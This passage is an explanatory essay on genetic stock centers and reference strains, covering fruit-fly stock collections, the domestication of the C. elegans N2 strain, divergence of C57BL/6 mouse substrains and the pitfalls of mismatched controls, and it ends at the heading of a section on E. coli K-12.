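The Mid-America center, at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, had excellent flies. Irwin Oster founded the collection in 1958, largely with duplicates of Hermann Muller's stocks. When Oster fell ill, his wife, Phyllis Oster, took over the daily work. A panel from the Genetics Society of America, which reviewed American fly collections in the mid-1990s, praised her care. It also found that the stock list still looked strikingly like Muller's, and that too many of the stocks were "archival", meaning of no further use for research. The records used inconsistent names and did not yet follow the FlyBase standard. The panel thought too few active fly laboratories were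 nearby to keep the managers in touch with what researchers wanted, and it recommended hiring a full-time curator with a doctorate in fly genetics. In 1997 the center lost its federal funding and closed. About a quarter of its stocks went to Bloomington.

Many researchers disagreed with the panel and considered Mid-America invaluable. It also supplied flies to schools and colleges for teaching. A collection of Muller's stocks would have been a respectable archive, but Mid-America's funders were paying for a collection that researchers would use.

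The European center at Umeå, in northern Sweden, kept its records up to date. Its senior stock keeper, Karin Ekström, converted the names on the labels, some of them handwritten, to the FlyBase standard. But the center had no dependable source of funding. Germany was among the countries that did not pay the voluntary subscription, even though German laboratories supported the center and their field was thriving. The European Commission had helped to pay for scientific infrastructure between 1994 and 1998, but its next five-year program excluded running costs. Umeå then tried charging for each stock, but banks charged too much to handle so many currencies, and Ekström, who had to process the payments, could not keep up. The center closed in 2000 and sent most of its stocks to a new one in Kyoto.

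Bloomington also had to start charging users in those years, but most of its funding came from national agencies that could agree on a policy and enforce it. Umeå served Europe, and no funder was responsible for the whole continent.

The US National Drosophila Species Stock Center kept more than 1,500 stocks from some 300 species, many of which are hard to rear. The center now lists eleven recipes for fly food, with ingredients that include cactus powder and instant mashed potato, and some species stop laying eggs when the weather changes. In the 1990s customers complained that they had received the wrong flies. One major donor spoke of "disasters", and a member of the oversight committee was so frustrated by the lack of checking that he wanted to resign. The NSF pressed for new management, the existing managers wanted to retire, and the collection moved to Tucson, Arizona.

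It has moved twice more since. McCluskey and colleagues reported it at the University of California San Diego in 2017, and it is now at Cornell University, where Bangham found twelve undergraduates each looking after the flies for a few hours a week. Student labor is cheap and flexible, but students tend to leave campus during the holidays. Bilder and Irvine single out centers for species other than *Drosophila melanogaster* as being at financial risk, because ecologists and evolutionary biologists value the flies highly but order few of them. A center that depends on fees therefore earns the least from the stocks that are hardest to replace.

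### Why no single center serves all of biology

Funders had worried about this patchwork as early as the late 1930s. Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, noticed that Rockefeller and the Carnegie Institution were both paying for collections of living stocks, and he feared that such collections were multiplying needlessly. He asked Vannevar Bush, the head of Carnegie, whether they might fund one center for flies, mice, rabbits, fungi and everything else. He proposed a conference to get biologists' opinions, and the US National Research Council held it in Washington in 1941.

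The delegates rejected the idea. They held that the scientists who worked most actively with a strain were the best people to maintain it, whether they were employed by a university, a museum or the government, and that a variety of institutions was safer than a single one. But they accepted that someone should coordinate funding, and the council set up a committee for that purpose.

The delegates were specialists in keeping stocks, so they had a stake in the answer. Later events partly support their view. Reviewers faulted both Mid-America and Umeå for having too few fly geneticists around them, and even close relatives of the common fruit fly can take a lot of special knowledge to keep, as the Species center shows. The evidence on safety is more mixed. When Mid-America and Umeå failed, other centers, Bloomington and Kyoto, preserved many of their stocks. But the centers that failed were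 small, and much of Bloomington's advantage comes from its size.

Fly geneticists have compromised by keeping stocks at several large centers. Jung and colleagues list six besides Bloomington, each with its own specialties, including Vienna, with more than 37,000 stocks, and Kyoto, with more than 25,000. Microbiologists, who can freeze or freeze-dry most of what they study, come closer to Weaver's plan. The American Type Culture Collection keeps about 18,000 strains of bacteria and 7,600 of fungi in one place.

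## What a reference strain is: the worm strain N2

A stock center can send the same mutant to every laboratory, but researchers can learn from the mutant only by comparing it with animals that lack the mutation. A reference strain is the strain a research community agrees to use as its standard for such comparisons. Fly geneticists use several, including Canton-S and Oregon-R. Nearly all researchers who study *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimeter long, use one strain, N2.

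"Wild type" means whatever strain or allele a researcher treats as normal in an experiment, and many papers use the term for the reference strain. *Genetic mapping of lifespan and mitochondrial stress response in C. elegans* treats both N2 and a strain from Hawaii as wild type. A reference strain also may not be typical of its species. *Impairing one sensory modality enhances another by reconfiguring peptidergic signalling* calls N2 "wild-type" but explains in the same passage that it reacts to oxygen differently from worms in nature. A reference genome sequence is a text in a database, and it can differ from the DNA of the reference strain, which is a living population.

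### From Bristol to Brenner

L. N. Staniland collected the ancestors of N2 in Bristol, England, around 1951, and the biologist Ellsworth Dougherty took their descendants to California. *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication* (Weber, De and colleagues, 2010) reports that researchers there kept two separate stocks from 1956, one in sterile liquid food and the other on agar plates with *E. coli* as food. In 1964 Dougherty sent worms to Sydney Brenner in Cambridge, who wanted an animal simple enough to show how genes control development and the nervous system. Brenner listed his worms in a notebook under N, for nematode. The geneticist Jonathan Hodgkin thinks that N1 was a different kind of worm, which came from Brenner's own compost heap (*Why do we call the WT strain N2?*).

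Brenner's 1974 paper, *The genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans*, made the worm a standard subject for geneticists. Brenner had produced his mutants in N2, so anyone who wanted to work with them needed N2 as a control. Each mutant that a laboratory later made in N2 gave other laboratories another reason to use the strain, whether or not it was typical of the species.

The worm's biology also helps, because most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites that fertilize their own eggs. When a worm's two copies of a gene differ, on average half of its offspring inherit two identical copies, so the proportion of genes with differing copies halves each generation. After ten generations, only about one in a thousand of the genes that differed at the start still do, and the strain is almost uniform without any effort from the experimenter.

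Worms also survive freezing, which fruit flies do not yet do reliably. By Weber and colleagues' figures, N2 accumulates about 27 single-letter changes in its DNA over 100 generations, or a little more than a year. A laboratory that thaws a fresh tube every year discards that year's mutations. The worm community's stock center also supplies an "Ancestral" N2 from material frozen in 1969, and *Life-History, Stress-Resistance, and Transcriptomic Variation Among a Mexican Caenorhabditis elegans Isolate* cites an estimate that fewer than six generations separate the supplied worms from the frozen ones. Nobody can thaw an older N2, though, and by 1969 the strain had already lived in laboratories for about 18 years.

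### The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center

The stock center is the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center at the University of Minnesota. It opened at the University of Missouri with a contract from the US National Institute on Aging, in 1978 by the center's own account and in 1979 according to *From nematode to Nobel* (Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues, 2025). It filled 15 requests in its first year. It moved to Minnesota in 1992 and now holds more than 27,000 strains and fills about 30,000 requests a year. The center's director and curator helped write *From nematode to Nobel*, which argues for continued public funding, but its figures give a good idea of how much work a stock center saves other laboratories. The center has received more than 40,000 requests for the 917 strains deposited by one laboratory, run by the Nobel laureate H. Robert Horvitz.

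Four full-time and two part-time staff run the center. In 2019 Bloomington needed about 55 mostly part-time stock keepers for a collection less than three times as large. Bloomington also sent out nearly seven times as many cultures, but much of the difference in staffing comes from freezing, because worms stored in liquid nitrogen don't need feeding. The center keeps frozen samples in two buildings and a complete copy of the collection in Fort Collins, Colorado. Some samples have remained viable for more than 40 years.

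Freezing also makes it easier for a stock center to keep rarely ordered strains as well as popular ones. The worm center averages little more than one request per strain each year, far fewer than a Bloomington stock needs to pay for itself, but it can afford to keep a strain that nobody has ordered for decades. Ambros and colleagues report that new findings have repeatedly led researchers back to mutants frozen long before.

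An academic laboratory pays $30 a year for an account and $10 per strain, so 20 strains cost $230, a little over half of what Bloomington charges for 20 fly stocks. Companies pay $150 per strain. Academic users who cannot pay can ask for a waiver. Since March 2026 the center has charged an extra $1 per strain for orders from abroad. NIH requires the center to recover part of its costs through these fees. NIH contributed $409,770 in fiscal year 2024, under a grant that runs until February 2027, according to NIH RePORTER's *Caenorhabditis Genetics Center*. If nearly all requests come from academic users who pay, strain fees bring in about $300,000 a year, so the center probably depends on its grant much more than Bloomington does.

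Staff at the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center check new strains and clear them of contaminants before freezing them. But the center's *Conditions of Use* state that strain descriptions come from the donors and that the center cannot guarantee a stock's genotype.

### How the laboratory changed N2

N2 worms spread out and feed alone on a plate of bacteria. Most wild strains gather in groups, often at the edge of the food, where the bacteria grow thickest. Geneticists traced the difference to *npr-1*, a gene for a receptor on nerve cells. N2's version of the receptor differs from the usual one by a single amino acid. The difference looked like natural variation, because twelve other strains that biologists had reportedly collected from the wild between 1971 and 2003 also fed alone and carried N2's version of the gene.

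The one exception was a strain called LSJ1, which fed in groups and carried the usual version. It apparently descended from the stock that researchers in California had kept in liquid. If LSJ1 really came from the Bristol worms, N2's version must have arisen in the laboratory, and the twelve "wild" strains must have been N2 under other names. If LSJ1 was a different wild strain with the wrong label, N2's version could have arisen in the wild.

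Weber and colleagues sequenced LSJ1 to find out. After removing apparent errors in the published N2 sequence, they counted 1,208 small differences between the two strains, including 877 changes to a single letter of DNA. The worm genome has about 100 million letters, and each has about a 2.7 in a billion chance of mutating per generation, so two lines bred apart accumulate about 0.54 single-letter differences per generation. At that rate, 877 differences take about 1,620 generations, or 18 years at four days per generation. This fits the recorded history of two laboratory stocks from the same source. The team concluded that N2's version of *npr-1* had arisen in culture and that the twelve solitary strains were N2 or its descendants.

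Only 72 of the 1,208 differences were likely to alter a protein, but the two strains behave very differently. After an hour on a plate, nearly 90 percent of LSJ1 worms were at the border of the food, compared with 32 percent of N2 worms. N2 laid 96 percent of its eggs within two days, while LSJ1 laid 78 percent.

Much of the difference in feeding comes from how the worms respond to oxygen. Wild worms avoid the 21 percent oxygen in air and keep moving until they reach a place with less, such as a thick patch of bacteria. McGrath, Rockman and colleagues (2009), in *Quantitative mapping of a digenic behavioral trait implicates globin variation*, found that N2 and a wild strain from Hawaii respond in opposite ways when oxygen and carbon dioxide change together. They traced the difference to *npr-1* and a second gene, *glb-5*, which some nerve cells use to make a protein related to hemoglobin.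 According to *Cross-Modulation of Homeostatic Responses to Temperature, Oxygen and Carbon Dioxide*, N2's *npr-1* receptor is overactive and dampens signals from the oxygen-sensing circuit while the worm feeds, and its *glb-5* does not work properly. N2 therefore keeps feeding in ordinary air.

Genetic drift alone might explain how N2's version of *npr-1* spread, so Weber and colleagues tested whether laboratory conditions favor it. They crossed N2 with the Hawaiian strain and let the descendants mate at random for ten generations. They then founded 1,000 lines from these worms and, for nine more generations, moved one worm from each line to a fresh plate without selecting for any trait. If neither version had an advantage, each should have ended up in about half of the lines. But 841 lines had N2's version and 136 had the Hawaiian one. Farther along the same chromosome, N2's share was 46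 percent, so the selection acted on *npr-1* or something close to it.

The experiment did not show what gave these worms their advantage. Weber and colleagues suggest that solitary worms, or worms that do not burrow into the agar, are easier to pick up when people move worms between plates. Another possibility is that these worms breed faster. Zhao, Long and colleagues compared N2 with worms that carried the ancestral versions of both genes and found that N2 matured faster, made more sperm and ate more, regardless of how the worms foraged. In either case, routine handling could favor solitary worms without anyone intending it.

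Besides feeding, the *npr-1* variant affects body size, the number of offspring and susceptibility to infection, according to *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant*. The overactive receptor also strengthens N2's tendency to flee carbon dioxide, which a researcher working only with N2 might take for normal worm behavior. *Avoidance of hydrogen sulfide is modulated by external and internal states* similarly reports that N2 speeds up more than wild strains do when exposed to hydrogen sulfide. Frézal and Félix (2015), in *C. elegans outside the Petri dish*, call N2 "a laboratory animal". None of the more than 200 wild strains whose genomes biologists had published by the time of *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* has N2's version of *npr-1*, *glb-5* or a third gene, *nath-10*.

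### Different worms called N2

Two laboratories that order N2 from the center may receive different worms. The center supplies one stock of hermaphrodites and another that includes males, and researchers have used both as wild type. Hermaphrodites from the stock with males have a median lifespan about 11 percent longer. *A fln-2 mutation affects lethal pathology and lifespan in C. elegans* traces the difference to a mutation in the gene *fln-2*. If a laboratory made a new mutant from the longer-lived stock and compared it with worms from the other, a mutation with no effect on aging would seem to lengthen life by about 11 percent.

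The reference genome sequence matched no living stock exactly. The original sequencing project had used DNA from several N2 stocks, which Weber and colleagues report are no longer available. When the team first compared LSJ1 with the published sequence, it found 3,246 apparent differences. But at 2,038 of these positions, at least four of six other N2-derived strains had the same DNA as LSJ1, so the published sequence was probably wrong. That error rate, about one in 50,000 letters, was better than the project had promised, but the errors made some genes look broken when they probably work.

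Worm researchers worked with the stock center to sequence VC2010, a widely available strain derived from N2, so that the sequence would match a living strain. *WormBase in 2022*, an update on the community's database, describes the new sequence as more complete than the older one. *Comprehensive detection of structural variation and transposable element differences* reports that it has 53 more predicted genes and 1.8 million more letters of DNA, and that it closes 98 percent of the remaining gaps. Anyone who doubts part of the VC2010 sequence can order the worms and check it. Researchers have since produced a sequence with no gaps for a related species, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. *A gap-free, telomere-to-telomere genome assembly for the Caenorhabditis briggsae reference strain AF16* presents this sequence, which comes from CGC2, a genetically uniform line that they derived from that species'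 reference strain.

### Should a community rely on one strain?

As the white-eyed flies showed, a mutant needs a control that shares its genetic background. The argument for a single reference strain is that mutants from different laboratories need a common background too, or nobody can compare them with one another.

A third premise is that results become more useful as they accumulate on the same background. A researcher with a new N2 mutant can cross it with thousands of existing ones and compare the offspring directly. If the community had divided its work among five strains, she would often have to backcross a mutation into a different background first. The last premise is that what researchers learn from the reference strain usually holds for other strains. Together, these premises imply that a community should do most of its work on one strain.

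The first three premises are hard to dispute, but the last is an empirical claim that holds better for some traits than for others. It has held very well for basic cell biology. Horvitz's laboratory worked out how worm cells kill themselves during development, and the same pathway operates in humans. *let-7*, a gene for a tiny regulatory RNA, was first found in worms and has the same sequence across most of the animal kingdom. Findings that also hold in humans are unlikely to fail in a Hawaiian worm. But the premise has already failed for feeding, responses to gases and the timing of reproduction.

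Testing more N2 worms does not help with this, because they all have almost the same genome. Ten thousand of them give a precise estimate for N2 but no information about how other strains would behave. N2 is also a poor choice if only one strain is tested, because laboratories have unintentionally selected it for life on a plate. Sterken, Snoek and colleagues (2015), in *The laboratory domestication of Caenorhabditis elegans*, conclude that natural strains better represent the behavior and physiology of the species. They also point out that N2 can mislead researchers looking for natural variation. When a geneticist crosses N2 with a wild strain to find the genes behind a trait, the large effects of N2's laboratory mutations can hide the smaller effects of natural ones.

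Defenders of a common standard can reply that biologists now have many wild strains to compare it with. *WormBase 2014* already described projects to sequence hundreds of them. A researcher who discovers something in N2 can check whether it holds in a dozen wild strains, which laboratories can freeze soon after collecting them so that they don't adapt to the laboratory as N2 did. She can also put the ancestral versions of *npr-1* and *glb-5* into N2 and see whether the result changes. A well-studied strain's peculiarities are also easier to find, since researchers discovered what these two genes do by comparing N2 with other worms.

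This answers the objection only if researchers do the checks, which take work. Repeating a behavioral test in twelve strains takes about twelve times as long, and testing a mutation means first putting it into each strain. The extra work makes most sense for traits such as behavior, growth and lifespan, where N2 has proved unusual or where even N2 stocks differ from one another. The checks are much harder in mice, because the most widely used strain, C57BL/6, takes months rather than days to produce a new generation.

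## Inbred mice and the C57BL/6 substrains

Worms become genetically uniform by fertilizing their own eggs. Mice cannot do this, so geneticists mate brothers with sisters for at least twenty consecutive generations to produce an inbred strain, whose members are almost genetically identical apart from their sex. The most widely used inbred strain is C57BL/6, known as "black 6" for its coat. Two of the main colonies with that name have been bred separately since 1951, and their mice now differ in how they handle sugar, how well they see and how strongly they react to cocaine. Many researchers still report only that their mice were C57BL/6.

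### Why geneticists wanted near-identical mice

Clarence Cook Little studied the inheritance of coat color in mice at Harvard. The Scientist's *The First Black 6* reports that he drew on the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen's finding that inbreeding could fix an organism's traits. In 1909 Little began mating brothers with sisters to make DBA, the first inbred mouse strain.

Little wanted to know why some mice get cancer and others do not. One way to study a tumor was to transplant it into other mice, but a mouse usually rejects tissue from an unrelated one, so the result depended on the genes of both animals. Yoshiki, Ballard and Perez (2022), in *Genetic quality*, credit Little and his colleague Ernest Tyzzer with developing a genetic theory of which transplants succeed and confirming it by experiment between 1914 and 1916. Inbred strains also differed in their rates of cancer. If two strains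 live in the same conditions and only one often develops tumors, the likely cause is a genetic difference between them.

Identical mice are useful beyond cancer research. In a mixed population, part of the variation between animals comes from their genes, and the number of animals an experiment needs rises in proportion to the variation. If genes account for half of the variation in a trait, uniform mice give the same precision with half as many animals. Researchers can also order nearly the same mice again years later, which is impossible with a sample from a mixed population.

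Little started the C57 strains in 1921 with mice from the breeder Abbie Lathrop. He mated female number 57 with her brother, number 52, according to the mouse supplier Inotiv's leaflet *C57BL/6JOlaHsd, C57BL/6NHsd, C57BL/6JRccHsd*. In 1929 he founded the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine. It began selling mice to other researchers in the 1930s. If each laboratory had inbred its own mice instead, the work would have taken years, and every laboratory would have ended up with a different strain, because chance determines which alleles a line keeps.

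### The arithmetic of brother-sister mating

Inbreeding removes genetic variation at a rate that geneticists can calculate. Let H(t) be the chance that a mouse in generation t has two different copies of a gene, as a fraction of the chance at the start. The mouse gets one copy from each parent. Since its parents are brother and sister, both copies must come from the same two grandparents.

Half of the time, the two copies come from different grandparents. Those grandparents are the parents of generation t−1, so their copies differ with probability H(t−1), as they would in one of their own offspring. The other half of the time, both copies come from the same grandparent. In half of these cases they are duplicates of a single copy and cannot differ. In the rest they are that grandparent's own two copies, which differ with probability H(t−2). Together, these cases give:

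H(t) = H(t−1)/2 + H(t−2)/4

If the founding pair is unrelated, H is 1 for the founders and for their offspring. It falls to 0.75 after one round of brother-sister mating, 0.625 after two and 0.5 after three. After twenty rounds it is about 0.014, so the inbreeding coefficient, 1 minus H, is about 0.986. In 1952, a committee on mouse genetics made twenty generations the minimum for an inbred strain. The Jackson Laboratory's *Nomenclature of Inbred Mice* also requires all the mice to trace back to a single pair in the twentieth generation or later. Otherwise, two branches that separated in the fifth generation could each become uniform but keep different alleles.

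After the first few generations, each new one removes about 19 percent of the remaining variation. Mice therefore need 33 generations to reduce H to one in a thousand, while self-fertilizing worms need ten. Ten generations take two to three years at the Jackson Laboratory, so the 20 generations needed to make an inbred strain take at least four to six years.

### Why uniformity does not last

This calculation covers only the variation present in the founders, but new mutations keep arising. Taconic Biosciences, another mouse supplier, cites a rate of 7.9 mutations per billion letters of DNA per generation. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion letters, so each egg or sperm carries about 21 new mutations.

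Suppose a colony continues through one breeding pair in each generation. The two mice have four copies of most genes between them, and so about 84 new mutations in all. Each new mutation is on one of the four copies, so if it is harmless, it has a one in four chance of eventually becoming fixed, meaning that every later mouse has it. On average, about 21 new mutations per generation are therefore fixed. A colony of a hundred pairs has a hundred times as many new mutations, but each is a hundredth as likely to become fixed. The long-run rate at which harmless mutations become fixed through this process, called genetic drift, therefore does not depend on the size of the colony.

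Colony size affects how quickly a particular mutation spreads. In a small colony, it can reach every mouse within a few generations, before anyone notices it. Mildly harmful mutations are also more likely to become fixed in small colonies, because chance can outweigh the disadvantage.

Separate colonies fix different mutations. According to The Jackson Laboratory's *There is no such thing as a C57BL/6 mouse!*, a colony becomes a new substrain once 20 generations separate it from its source, counting the generations on both sides. Two colonies can reach that point in two to three years, after ten generations each. At 21 mutations per generation, they will by then differ by about 420 mutations that are already fixed or will be in time. Most have no effect, and the rest can be hard to spot. *DSS Colitis Model*, a 2026 guide to a mouse model of bowel disease, notes that most mutations are recessive,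 so they show only in animals with two copies, and that breeders cannot detect them by looking at the mice.

### How C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N differ

The two main substrains are C57BL/6J, from the Jackson Laboratory, and C57BL/6N, from NIH. *A comparative phenotypic and genomic analysis of C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mouse strains* (Simon, Greenaway and colleagues, 2013) dates their separation to 1951, when NIH received mice from the Jackson colony after 32 generations of inbreeding. By 2013 the two had been apart for about 220 generations.

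C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N both became standards. In 1998 a panel of scientists chose C57BL/6J as the source of the mouse reference genome, citing its wide use, how well it bred and their confidence in its pedigree (quoted in *Parallel universes of Black Six biology*). An international project to disable every mouse gene later chose C57BL/6N. Researchers therefore often want to compare a mutant from one substrain with older findings from the other.

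To find the genetic differences, Simon and colleagues compared DNA from C57BL/6N with the reference genome and at first counted 681,220 small variants, most of which were errors. A second C57BL/6J sequence let them discard variants that came from mistakes in the reference, and further filtering left 10,794 candidates. They then tested every candidate that would alter a protein, along with a sample of the others, in four mice of each substrain. They confirmed 34 single-letter changes and two small deletions in protein-coding sequence, as well as 43 larger changes, such as long insertions and deletions, of which 15 overlapped a gene. That makes 51 genes that differ between the substrains, though many of the changes probably have no effect.

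Four European mouse centers also gave both substrains the same physical and behavioral tests. In 27 measurements, at least three centers found a significant difference in the same direction. For example, C57BL/6N mice had more fat and stayed on a rotating rod for less time. This kind of agreement appeared in 21 percent of measurements in the real data and 7 percent when the team shuffled the results at random, so perhaps as many as a third of the 27 could be coincidences. The rest are hard to dismiss because they appeared in several laboratories with different equipment and diets.

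Researchers have linked some of these differences to specific genes. C57BL/6J mice lack five of the coding segments of *Nnt*, the gene for a mitochondrial enzyme that helps cells resist oxidative damage. They also clear sugar from the blood more slowly than C57BL/6N mice. *The genetic basis of obesity-associated type 2 diabetes (diabesity)* reports that adding a normal *Nnt* gene restored their insulin secretion and handling of sugar. This is a rescue experiment, the step missing from the study of white-eyed flies. The size of the effect is still disputed, because other groups have found that losing *Nnt* makes little or no difference. In 2026, *Whole‐body glucose tolerance is impaired in male and female congenic mice* again reported poorer handling of sugar in mice without the enzyme.

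C57BL/6N mice have a one-letter deletion in *Crb1*, a gene that helps keep the layers of the retina in order. The mutation, called *rd8*, shortens the protein and causes white flecks and slow degeneration in the retina. Between 23 and 69 percent of C57BL/6N mice had flecks in at least one eye, depending on the center, while no C57BL/6J mice had any. C57BL/6N mice also needed stripes about a quarter wider than C57BL/6J mice did in a test of how fine a pattern they could follow. Poor vision can complicate tests meant to measure something else. C57BL/6N mice were slower to find a hidden platform in a pool of water, a standard test of spatial memory, but Simon and colleagues point out that this may be because they couldn't see the landmarks well.

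The third well-studied mutation changes one amino acid in the protein made by *Cyfip2* in C57BL/6N mice. These mice react less to cocaine and methamphetamine than C57BL/6J mice do. The review *The WAVE complex in developmental and adulthood brain disorders* reports that engineering the same change into other mice also weakened their response to repeated doses of cocaine. This is much stronger evidence of the mutation's effect than a comparison of the two substrains, which differ in dozens of other genes.

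Even with the right substrain, a result can depend on the laboratory. The four centers followed the same written procedure to measure how far mice walked in an open arena, a test of activity and anxiety. C57BL/6J mice were more active in two centers, C57BL/6N mice were more active in a third, and the fourth found no significant difference. The team checked the remaining differences it knew of between the centers, such as whether the arenas had transparent walls, and none explained the pattern.

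### A wrong conclusion about the liver

An overdose of the painkiller acetaminophen damages the liver. Researchers wanted to know whether JNK2, an enzyme that relays signals inside cells, makes the damage worse. They compared normal mice with knockout mice, in which the gene for JNK2 is disabled. Different groups reported that the knockouts suffered less damage, the same amount, or more.

A group at NIH was among those that had reported more liver damage in JNK2 knockouts, which implied that JNK2 protects the liver. Bourdi, Davies and Pohl (2011), in *Mispairing C57BL/6 Substrains of Genetically Engineered Mice and Wild-Type Controls*, showed that the choice of control mice could reverse that conclusion. They gave acetaminophen to the knockouts and to two sets of controls, C57BL/6J and C57BL/6NJ. Jackson had started the C57BL/6NJ colony in 2005 with C57BL/6N mice from NIH. After 24 hours,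 the researchers measured ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. The C57BL/6J mice had the least damage, the C57BL/6NJ mice had the most, and the knockouts fell in between.

Suppose, for illustration, that ALT averages 1,000 units in the C57BL/6J mice, 2,000 in the knockouts and 3,000 in the C57BL/6NJ mice. The knockouts have 1,000 units more than the C57BL/6J mice, which suggests that JNK2 protects the liver, but 1,000 fewer than the C57BL/6NJ mice, which suggests that JNK2 harms it. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of JNK2, because the knockouts had a C57BL/6N background. The first combines the 2,000 units added by that background with the 1,000 removed by the loss of JNK2.

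Bourdi and colleagues concluded that JNK2 makes the damage worse. Other experiments support the key premise that C57BL/6N mice are more vulnerable to acetaminophen. One is a direct comparison by Duan, Davis and colleagues, *Differential susceptibility to acetaminophen-induced liver injury in sub-strains of C57BL/6 mice* (2016). But Bourdi and colleagues say only that mismatched substrains "may have" caused the conflicting results in the literature. Showing that a mismatch can reverse a finding does not prove that it explains every disagreement about JNK2.

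Some findings survive this check. *Deficiency of Interleukin-15 Enhances Susceptibility to Acetaminophen-Induced Liver Injury in Mice* reports a study of knockouts with a C57BL/6N background, during which the team learned of the problem. They crossed the mutation into C57BL/6J for four generations and repeated the test. In both backgrounds, the knockouts suffered more damage than their matched controls.

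Other findings have been overturned. Mice lacking two immune genes, *Ccl2* and *Cx3cr1*, developed early damage to the retina, and researchers had attributed it to the loss of those genes. *Ccl2, Cx3cr1 and Ccl2/Cx3cr1 chemokine deficiencies* explains that the mice also carried *rd8*, which caused the damage. In 2022, *Metabolic differences and differentially expressed genes between C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mice substrains* found that researchers were still mixing the two substrains or not stating which one they had used.

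### What backcrossing removes and what it leaves

A researcher whose mutation is in the wrong background can move it by backcrossing, the procedure that produced the matched white-eyed and red-eyed flies. Mouse geneticists often need to do this because the first stem cells they used to disable genes came from a group of strains called 129, which breed poorly. The background can also change the disease a mutation causes. Yoshiki and colleagues describe two mutations that make mice obese and diabetic. In C57BL/6 the diabetes is temporary, but in a related strain, C57BLKS/J, it is severe and lasts for life.

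Repeated backcrossing produces a congenic strain, which matches a standard strain except for one stretch of chromosome. George Snell developed the method at the Jackson Laboratory in the 1940s to study why mice reject transplants, according to an online textbook from Mouse Genome Informatics, the mouse community's database. He later won a Nobel Prize for this work.

The donor strain's expected share of the DNA halves with each cross on chromosomes that don't carry the mutation, as in the flies, and is (1/2)^N after N crosses. Donor DNA close to the mutation disappears much more slowly, because the breeder has to choose offspring that inherit the mutation, and they usually inherit the DNA around it too. This nearby DNA is lost only when paired chromosomes break and swap segments at a point between it and the mutation.

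Geneticists measure this kind of distance in centimorgans. An exchange separates two points one centimorgan apart in about 1 percent of offspring. Each cross gives another chance for an exchange, so after N crosses the nearest one on each side is on average about 100/N centimorgans from the mutation, and roughly 200/N centimorgans of donor DNA remain around the mutation.

| Crosses | Expected donor share, unlinked DNA | Expected donor segment around the mutation |
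|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 percent | 40 centimorgans |
| 10 | 0.1 percent | 20 centimorgans |
| 20 | 0.0001 percent | 10 centimorgans |

The formula for the segment is approximate, especially after few crosses, when the segment can reach the end of the chromosome. But it shows why ten more crosses help so little, since they cut the unlinked share a thousandfold but the segment only by half. The mouse genome is roughly 1,500 centimorgans long, so after ten crosses the segment makes up more than 1 percent of it, over ten times the expected share of unlinked donor DNA. Breeders can speed this up by testing each generation's DNA and choosing the offspring with the least donor material, but they can never remove the segment entirely, as Yoshiki and colleagues note.

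Suppose a researcher disables a gene close to *Nnt* in C57BL/6N mice and backcrosses the mutation to C57BL/6J ten times. The mutants will probably keep the working copy of *Nnt* from C57BL/6N, while their C57BL/6J controls have the broken one. If the mutants clear sugar faster, the disabled gene will seem to be the cause, even though *Nnt* could be. Such crosses are routine. *Rapid Knockout and Reporter Mouse Line Generation and Breeding Colony Establishment* says that researchers who use knockout cells from C57BL/6N usually have to mate the resulting mice with helper strains on a C57BL/6J background. It estimates that about 20 centimorgans of C57BL/6N DNA remain after ten generations.

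The recipient strain can also cause problems. The Jackson Laboratory describes a Harvard group that attributed an immune deficiency to a gene it had disabled. The real cause was a mutation in the C57BL/6 substrain the group had used for backcrossing, and the deficiency disappeared when the group crossed its mice to a C57BL/6 substrain from another supplier. Control mice from the first substrain would have revealed the error early. Researchers can now sometimes avoid backcrossing by editing the gene directly in the substrain they want to use.

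### Restarting colonies from frozen embryos

Because drift builds up with each generation, a breeder can limit it by restarting from an earlier generation. The geneticist D. W. Bailey discussed frozen embryos as a possible solution in a 1977 paper. *Methods for maintaining genetic stability of inbred animal strains* (Taft, Eicher and Wiles, 2005), the Jackson Laboratory's patent application for such a program, cites that paper. The program began in 2003. According to the laboratory's *Patented Genetic Stability Program (GSP)*, the laboratory rebuilds its foundation stocks, from which all the mice it sells descend, every five generations from frozen embryos of known pedigree.

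All of the Jackson Laboratory's current C57BL/6J mice descend from one breeding pair, whose female the laboratory calls Eve. According to GEN's *Jax Labs eBook*, the mice the laboratory sells are at most seven generations removed from her. At 21 mutations per generation, they will have gained up to about 150 since Eve. A colony bred continuously since 2003, at about four generations a year, would have fixed nearly 2,000. *The Genome of C57BL/6J "Eve", the Mother of the Laboratory Mouse Genome* (Sarsani, Raghupathy and colleagues, 2019) reports the sequence of Eve's DNA, which matches today's C57BL/6J mice better than the original reference genome did. Worm researchers did much the same with the VC2010 strain.

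Taconic also restarts its inbred strains from frozen embryos, every five years, according to Taconic Biosciences' *Webinar Review*. A Jackson press release, BioSpace's *The Jackson Laboratory Patented Program Freezes Genetic Drift in Its Tracks*, nevertheless calls Jackson's program the only one of its kind. The program limits genetic drift but doesn't stop it, because mutations still arise between restarts.

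Restarting also cannot undo mutations that the frozen embryos already carry. Every C57BL/6J mouse that Jackson sells carries the *Nnt* deletion, and the program preserves it. Restarting does not bring C57BL/6J closer to C57BL/6N either, because C57BL/6N has its own mutations, which became fixed in other colonies.

The program has no effect on mice after they leave Jackson. A laboratory that buys C57BL/6J mice and breeds them itself starts a new line, which drifts at the usual rate. *Substrains of C57BL/6J mice display altered metabolic traits suggestive of metabolic drift* (2015) compared mice from two such colonies descended from the same supplier's mice. The researchers kept both groups in the same environment, but one tended to have larger livers with more of certain fats. Its liver cells also differed in the activity of one gene involved in breaking down fat.

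Yoshiki and colleagues advise laboratories to replace their breeding mice with new ones from a commercial supplier at least every ten generations. A laboratory with its own mutant strain cannot buy replacements, so they recommend freezing embryos or sperm and restarting the strain from them every ten generations.

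## The E. coli K-12 lineage and its stock center

Worm and mouse geneticists each chose a standard strain and try to keep it the same. Most of the best-known strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* belong instead to K-12, a lineage, or family of strains, that descends from one ancestor through a recorded pedigree. These strains need not be identical, and researchers have spent decades deliberately adding mutations to them. To compare two of them, a researcher needs to know which changes each strain inherited and which it acquired on its own.

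### How K-12 became the standard

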